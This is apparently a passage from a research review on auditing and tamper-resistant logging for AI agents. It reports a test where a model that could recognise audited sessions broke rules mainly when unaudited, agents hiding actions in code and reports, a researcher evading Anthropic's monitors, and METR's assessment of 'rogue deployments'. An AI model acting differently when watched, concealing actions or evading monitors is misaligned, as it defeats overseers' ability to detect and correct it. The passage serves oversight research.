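If auditors check 20% of sessions, an agent that breaks the rules in every unaudited session and never in an audited one has a true violation rate of 80% and an estimated rate of zero. In a less extreme test with a real model, the model could recognise audited sessions, and planted text told it to take advantage of this. After 4,000 sessions, the auditors calculated an upper limit of 19.0% for the violation rate, but the actual rate was 20.5%. When the audits left no visible sign, the upper limit stayed above the actual rate throughout. This was one run with one model, and it does not show that agents look for signs of an audit unprompted.

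A protected log offers a simple way to meet this condition. Staff can wait until sessions have ended and their entries are safe, then choose at random which ones to audit, so the agent cannot know during a session whether that session will be audited. Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing afterwards wherever the stored record is enough to judge what happened.

### What tests with capable agents have shown

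There is little direct evidence that write restrictions work against capable agents. The HardLog experiments mainly measured speed and delay. Commey and Wu and colleagues tested whether protection held, but only on their own software and against attacks they chose.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* comes closer because its agents had a reason to hide what they had done and no way to alter their logs. They concealed it in their code and reports. This suggests that blocking one form of concealment may lead agents to use another, but the experiment had no comparison group with writable logs, so it cannot show that the restriction caused this behavior.

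A broader assessment of earlier models is moderately reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether agents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but warned that this risk could increase rapidly, as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

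METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic and act as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the company's monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in writing that monitors can read, which AISI's findings put in doubt.

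No published study appears to have given a current leading model root privileges, plenty of time and a strong reason to alter records behind a hardware write restriction, and then checked the storage from outside. Nor does any study appear to have tested agents for several months against a complete system of protected settings, a separate alert path, locked storage and human administrators. Guillotine and flexHEG have not been built, so they cannot yet be tested in these ways.

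A test of this kind could be run with invented records on an isolated network. Even if an agent failed in all 300 independent trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to that agent, those tasks and that version of the equipment.
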